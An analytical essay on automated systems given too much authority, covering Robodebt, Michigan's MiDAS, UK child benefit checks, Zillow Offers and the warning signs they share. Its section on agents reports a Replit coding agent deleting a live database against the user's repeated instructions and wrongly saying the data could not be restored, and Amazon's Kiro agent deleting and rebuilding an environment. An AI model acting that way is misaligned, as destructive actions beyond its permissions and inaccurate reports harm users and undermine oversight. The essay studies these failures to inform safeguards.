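In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms. Most of the managers were probably chief executives or board members. Each imagined that their firm needed extra capacity for the long term. Half, chosen at random, read that the work was standardised and clearly structured, while the rest read that it required judgement, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving.

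On a five-point scale, managers who read about the complex work were 0.54 points less willing to use AI instead of hiring a junior employee than those who read about the simple work. They rated human oversight only 0.15 points more important. That difference may be small because managers already rated oversight highly for simple work, which would leave little room for an increase.

These answers describe what managers would want in an imagined case. Evidence of what companies do is scarcer, and it suggests that people spend less time on oversight when they are busy. Jobindex instructs its recruiters to spend less time on each job during busy periods. Kaya and Bogers think this may explain why the gender balance of the recruiters' selections varied from month to month. They also cite an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when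 the AI was good, apparently because the experienced recruiters stopped paying attention.

The managers in the German survey expected to hire fewer people over the next two years because of AI, especially junior staff. A company that stops hiring junior recruiters saves their salaries now, but in ten years it may have nobody who has read enough applications to recognise a bad ranking of applicants.

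## Systems given more authority than their record supported

Some organisations have let software accuse people of fraud, trigger the suspension of their benefits or set the price of their homes before anyone had properly checked how often it was wrong. Inquiries, auditors, courts and company accounts have since documented several of these failures. Three involved public benefits in Australia, Michigan and the UK, one involved a company that bought homes, and two involved AI agents that deleted things they should have left alone. The cases differ in how much the organisation knew beforehand, how long it took to notice the errors and who bore the harm.

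### Robodebt

Australians on unemployment or student benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the government pays them less in fortnights when they earn more. But the tax office records earnings by the year. In 2015 the Department of Human Services started comparing the two sets of records to find people it had overpaid, a scheme later nicknamed Robodebt. Where it had no fortnightly figures, it spread the annual total evenly over the year, a method called income averaging.

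Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. Averaging gives the student an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which the student correctly reported earning nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the software calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight. The student appears to owe A$5,850 but was never overpaid.

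Income averaging works for people who earn the same amount all year, but people with steady jobs seldom claim unemployment benefit. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* describes an analysis by Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who had warned about the method in 2017. At the time, Whiteford thought officials "can't possibly have done that".

Before Robodebt, staff investigated mismatches themselves, often by contacting the employer. Under the scheme, the recipient had to explain the mismatch, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. If the recipient didn't, the department used the average and demanded the money. By late 2016 it was sending about 20,000 letters a week, roughly the number of cases staff had previously handled in a year.

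Very little evidence supported the authority given to Robodebt. According to the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a minister proposed the scheme as a budget measure in 2015, and a pilot began that year. The commission found that averaging, as the department used it, was inaccurate and unlawful. Government lawyers had already raised doubts about its legality in 2014. In the report's preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology".

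The errors soon became known. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, notes that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019. Tribunals rejected averaging in many individual cases, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out. The department generally didn't appeal, so the legality of averaging didn't reach a court that could settle it for everyone. The scheme ended when recipients took the government to the Federal Court. The government stopped raising debts on averages alone, and days later conceded that one such debt was unlawful.

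By then, Robodebt had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. In a 2020 settlement, the government agreed to repay A$751 million with A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. New evidence from the commission led to a second settlement, of A$475 million, which the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026. SBS reports about 125,000 registered claimants, so the average payment would be around A$3,800. Those who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

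Some recipients probably did owe money, but an average could not establish how much. The government therefore had no lawful basis for any debt that rested on averaging alone, so an overall error rate would mean little here.

### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency gave its software more power than Australia had given its own. From October 2013, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) could accuse a person of fraud, fine them and start collecting the money without an employee reviewing the case.

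MiDAS compared the income claimants reported with the wages employers reported paying. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, it spread each person's income evenly over a quarter, even if the claimant had truthfully reported earning nothing in some weeks. Someone who worked for the first six weeks of a quarter and claimed benefits for the other seven therefore seemed to have hidden seven weeks of wages.

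The software then sent a questionnaire. According to *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five claimants, the agency's rules treated anyone who did not reply within 10 days online, or 14 by post, as having committed fraud. The same applied to anyone who picked certain multiple-choice answers, even if they also said that they had not meant to give false information. MiDAS could not assess intent, which separates fraud from a mistake. The penalty was two to four times the overpayment, and the state could take the money from tax refunds and wages.

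One of the five, Patti Jo Cahoo, stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account ten months later, and she didn't answer it. In 2015 the agency demanded that she repay an alleged overpayment of $7,095 and pay a penalty of four times that amount, $28,380.

A consulting firm had advised the agency to have an examiner review the software's recommendations, but the examiner would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the software but not to agree with it. The firm also recommended spreading income over time, offering claimants fewer innocent explanations to choose from, and changing a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud.

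Published error rates for MiDAS range from 44% to 93% because they count different cases:

- Judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People with a strong case are more likely to appeal, so this figure may overstate the errors.
- The state's first review covered only some of the cases and found 93% of them wrong, as reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).
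- The final review covered 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had decided alone and 44% of the 22,589 that an investigator had also handled. These figures come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

The final review therefore reversed about 44,100 accusations, or 70%. Most of these people had been overpaid but had not intended to cheat. After such a reversal, someone in Cahoo's position would owe $7,095 instead of $35,475.

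Investigators may have prevented fewer than half of the errors, despite the gap between 85% and 44%, because the agency didn't assign cases to them at random and their cases may have been stronger from the start. Staff also had to apply the same rules as the software. When the agency was halfway through reviewing the cases with staff involvement, 72% of its reversals were due to averaged wages, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). An investigator who followed the averaging rule would have repeated the mistake. Another cause of errors was a fault in importing data, so MiDAS often accused people based on incomplete information, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

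A small trial would have been enough to discover this, because if an auditor had checked ten of the computer's findings at random, eight or nine would probably have been wrong. Instead, the system ran for 22 months. A state lawyer who had once directed the agency testified that the director had not followed his recommendations to change the rules for finding fraud. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. In August 2015 the director switched off automatic fraud decisions after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. The US Department of Labor then found that the practice had broken federal rules.

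Appeals were a poor guide to the problem because so few of the accused filed them. Judges resolved only 4,955 of these fraud cases, about 7% of the total. Some people never saw the accusation. Kristen Mendyk, another of the five claimants, said that the notices went to an old address and that she learned of them years later, after the state had taken $5,984 from her wages and tax refunds.

The state set out to refund more than $20.8 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people can usually seek damages when state officers violate their rights under the state constitution, as the ACLU of Michigan's *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency* explains. But a 2023 appeal ruling, reproduced in FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, held that two of the managers were immune from the claims of the four remaining plaintiffs. The state had sent them notices and given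 them a chance to appeal before it took any money, and no earlier case had clearly established that this was inadequate.

### Child benefit and airline records

The UK case began with a proper trial. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, who usually lose the right to it if they move abroad. In 2024 the Home Office checked a random sample of 200,000 claimants against airline passenger records and flagged those who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes what followed.

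HMRC knew the travel records were unreliable on their own. Somebody who cancelled a trip, or flew out and came home by ferry, could look like an emigrant. In the pilot, experienced staff therefore checked payroll records first and removed anyone who still had a job in the UK. HMRC stopped benefit payments to everyone else on the list and asked them to prove they lived in the country.

Experienced staff were not available for the first rollout, which began in August 2025. HMRC thought the payroll check was too difficult for their temporary replacements, so it moved the check to the end of the process. It also sent a longer form to people who had travelled to Europe. The Home Office accidentally searched five years of travel instead of one, and HMRC didn't notice until the rollout was under way.

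| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Payroll check | Before stopping payment | After stopping payment |
| Travel records searched | 12 months | Five years |
| Questions on the form for travellers to Europe | 14 | 73 |
| Ineligible | 54% | 38% |
| Eligible, or cleared by the payroll check | 46% | 59% |
| Undecided by April 2026 | None | 3% |

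The pilot's sample was random, so it probably represented claimants well, but the pilot did not test the process that HMRC went on to use. Staff agreed the first two changes to the process at a workshop in May 2025, and no senior official was responsible for the project as a whole. The board that had approved the data sharing didn't hear about the changes before it gave final approval.

The pilot also showed a problem unrelated to those changes. HMRC stopped payments to 3,656 people, and 1,411 of them, or 39%, turned out to be eligible. With 61% of the people on it ineligible, the list was a good reason to send letters but a weak reason to stop payments before asking any questions. HMRC expected eligible claimants to face only a small administrative burden. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* cites an internal document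 that said stopping payments would also prompt people to make contact.

HMRC says it did not use automated decision-making, because staff carried out each suspension. But staff opened 5,240 enquiries in the busiest week, and HMRC had judged them too inexperienced to do the check that would have caught many of the errors. Under the tests described earlier, the presence of staff would not be enough to show that human involvement was meaningful.

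HMRC started slowly, with 200 to 400 enquiries a week. But claimants had a month to respond, so it could not have learned much from the first cases before it began increasing the numbers in mid-September. Calls from claimants were the earliest sign of trouble. The calls HMRC handled rose from the equivalent of 4% of open enquiries in the week of 15 September to 13% two weeks later. After that, it stopped payments to about 14,200 more people. Formal complaints about child benefit checks, another indicator it could have used, never rose.

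By mid-October, calls, news reports and letters from members of parliament had made the problem obvious. HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of the month, ran the payroll check and automatically restored 5,327 payments. It acted far faster than the authorities in Australia or Michigan, but families still went without the money in the meantime. At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children receives £44.95 a week, so it would go without about £360 during an eight-week suspension. HMRC paid back the missing benefit, but by April 2026 it had paid compensation to only 51 people, totalling £3,200.

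The error rate depended heavily on when it was measured. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), wrote to Parliament that in December 2025 only 8% of closed cases had been ineligible. By July 2026 the share was 39%, because eligible people had replied quickly and the rest took months to resolve. HMRC also ended payments to people who never replied, so some of those it counted as ineligible may have been eligible. The number of people wrongly affected also depends on who is counted. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* refers to over 8,000 eligible claimants, but this leaves out those cleared by the payroll check. Marks's total is about 14,400.

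Errors were most common in Northern Ireland, where 744 of the 826 people who received enquiries (90%) were eligible. Many had flown out of the UK and returned through Ireland, crossing a land border where no passenger records are kept. An HMRC official told Parliament that the pilot may have been too small to reveal this problem, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*. That may be right, but if Northern Ireland's share of enquiries had been the same in the pilot as in the rollout, the pilot would have included about 127 cases there. The payroll check and the shorter search period may have reduced that number, but even 30 cases with 27 errors would have stood out to anyone who broke the results down by region.

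### Zillow Offers

In 2018 Zillow, a US property website, began using its own money to buy homes directly from their owners, planning to make light repairs and resell them within months. To set its offers, it used software to forecast what each home would sell for. In February 2021 it started using the Zestimate, its automated valuation, as the initial cash offer for some homes.

Zillow published the Zestimate's median error, which was about 2% for homes already on the market and about 7% for other homes. A 7% error on a $400,000 home is $28,000, which could easily exceed the profit on a resale. An inspection and further analysis were supposed to reduce that error before Zillow completed a purchase. But in November 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported that managers had sped up buying that year to catch up with a rival and had limited pricing experts' ability to question the software's valuations.

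Errors of this kind don't cancel out, because owners choose which offers to accept. Suppose 100 homes are each worth $400,000, and software values half of them 5% too high and half 5% too low. If 40 owners accept the high offers and 10 accept the low ones, the company pays an average of $412,000 per home, even though the average valuation across all 100 homes was right. Tests on past sales would not reveal this loss, because no owner in those tests could refuse an offer.

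In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. It then wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. On 2 November it announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It still owned about 9,800 homes and had agreed to buy roughly 8,200 more. The homes division lost $881 million that year.

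Zillow discovered its mistake within months because it had to report the loss in its own accounts. Shareholders lost money and some employees lost their jobs, while many sellers got a good price. A limit on unsold homes would have contained much of the damage. For example, Zillow could have stopped buying in any city where it had not yet resold most of the previous quarter's purchases at the forecast price.

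### Agents with access to live systems

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the US company Replit deleted a live database that belonged to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was using the agent to build an app. Lemkin had told the agent several times not to change anything without permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it.

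Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would automatically keep test databases separate from live ones. Without that separation, the agent had been able to delete live data, which its work did not require, and the only safeguard was a written instruction.

The second incident involved Amazon's own engineers. In December 2025, a disruption in part of China affected a service that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times reported two months later that the disruption lasted 13 hours and began when Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. Amazon disputed that AI was to blame, saying that an engineer had broader permissions than intended and that any tool could have caused the same problem.

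Even if Amazon is right, the agent had those permissions because it was working through the engineer's account, and nobody else had to approve the change. Amazon has since required a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems. IMDA's rule that an agent should have no more authority than its user would not have helped, because the user already had too much.

Neither company has published a record of tests that would have justified letting an agent delete a live system unsupervised. Both incidents came to light almost at once and did limited harm. They would have been much worse if there had been no backup, or if the agent had made thousands of small changes instead of one obvious deletion.

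### Signs that recur

Several features appear in more than one case. The table lists them with the earliest point at which a manager could have noticed each one, because a sign that appears only after the harm is less useful.

| Warning sign | Cases that show it | When a manager could have seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Savings or growth targets set before testing ended | Robodebt, child benefit, Zillow | Before launch |
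| A trial that differed from later use | Child benefit, and to some extent Zillow | Before launch |
| The person affected had to prove the software wrong | Robodebt, MiDAS, child benefit | Before launch |
| No reply counted against the person | Robodebt, MiDAS, child benefit | Before launch |
| A human check dropped or weakened to save time or staff | Robodebt, child benefit, Zillow | Before launch |
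| A limit that existed only in instructions | Replit | Before launch |
| Warnings that managers did not act on | Robodebt, MiDAS | Within months |
| High reversal rates on review or appeal | Robodebt, MiDAS, child benefit | Weeks to years after launch |

Early targets make it harder to slow down later. HMRC obtained funding in the autumn 2024 budget on the strength of interim pilot results. It assumed it would save £128 million in the first year by finding 20,475 ineligible claims. At the pilot's success rate, that would require about 33,600 enquiries, nine times as many as in the pilot. When the experienced staff were unavailable, postponing the rollout would have meant missing the target. Zillow set a growth target in 2019, when it told investors that it could be buying 5,000 homes a month within three to five years.

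Moving the burden of proof inconveniences people and also damages the evidence, because the organisation can no longer tell a guilty person from one who has moved house, missed an email or lost an old payslip. MiDAS recorded all of them as fraud, so a manager who looked only at the number of fraud findings would have thought the system was working extremely well. An organisation can avoid this by recording "no reply" as a separate result and having staff phone a random sample of the people who did not reply.

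A high reversal rate on appeal is strong evidence of a problem, but a system that draws few appeals may still have one. Appeals also tend to come late. In the child benefit case, incoming calls were a warning sign while HMRC was still expanding the scheme. HMRC could have agreed in advance to stop opening enquiries if calls exceeded, say, 12% of open cases in any week.

An internal audit later noted that the UK tax authority had no single senior official in charge of the project. This is the easiest of the problems to check for. An organisation can ask who is allowed to remove a safeguard between the trial and the launch, and whether that person has to tell whoever approved the trial.

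### Comparing the failures with the alternatives

These cases became public because they went badly. Systems that work don't prompt public inquiries, so a list of failures can't show how often delegation fails or how well the warning signs predict it. Suppose 100 organisations automate a decision and ten fail badly. Nine of the ten had set a savings target early, but so had 45 of the 90 that succeeded. An organisation with an early target would then have a 17% chance of failure, compared with 2% for one without. If 81 of the successful organisations had also set an early target, the chance would be 10% either way, and the target would not help predict failure. To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers would need to study the successes as well.

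People also make mistakes. In Michigan, judges reversed or changed 41% of all the agency's decisions that came before them in the year to September 2016, when the computer no longer decided fraud cases. HMRC's other child benefit checks find a problem in about half of cases. If HMRC had first cleared people with UK jobs, as it did in the pilot, about 49% of the remaining enquiries in the first rollout would have involved an ineligible claimant. By that measure, the airline records were about as good as HMRC's usual sources. HMRC harmed more people because it stopped their money first and did so to thousands of families within weeks.

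Some of the faults lay in the rule rather than in the software that applied it. One test is whether a careful employee following the same rule would have reached the same result. In Robodebt, the employee mostly would have. A clerk who averaged the student's income with a calculator would also have arrived at A$5,850, and the debt would have been just as unlawful. Staff had occasionally used averaging as a last resort before 2015. Automation made it the normal method and let the department apply it to hundreds of thousands of people. Adding a reviewer would have achieved little unless the reviewer was allowed to reject the rule. Much of what went wrong in MiDAS also came from its rules, but a careful employee would have noticed when a claimant wrote that the mistake was accidental.

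Robodebt allows only a weak comparison, because the department did not test income averaging against a random group of cases in which staff obtained the real payslips. Michigan has two sets of cases to compare, but they were probably different to begin with. Zillow can be compared with Opendoor, a larger rival that also used software to price homes. Opendoor made a gross profit on its homes in the quarter that led Zillow to close its home-buying business, so the market alone doesn't explain Zillow's losses. A year later, though, prices fell and Opendoor lost $928 million in one quarter. Zillow may have been worse at forecasting, or it may only have found out sooner how risky the business was.

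The two agent incidents don't show whether agents cause serious deletions more often than engineers do. Developers use such agents constantly, but nobody has published how many sessions end in a serious deletion or how often engineers do the same by hand. The incidents are still useful to anyone who sets limits, because blocking an unneeded permission has little downside, even if the accident it prevents is very rare.

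The UK has come closest to trying the alternative. In March 2026 HMRC restarted the child benefit checks with 50 cases a week. It restored the payroll check, added ferry and rail records, and excluded people in Northern Ireland who had left through Ireland. Most importantly, it now asks for evidence first and suspends payment only if the person doesn't reply within a month. By late July it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and closed about 650, and almost half of those closed involved an ineligible claimant. That share may well rise, since eligible people tend to reply first. HMRC made too many changes at once to show which helped most. Marks expects the total savings to be lower than the £350 million first forecast, but HMRC is still finding ineligible claims while continuing to pay families who reply in time.
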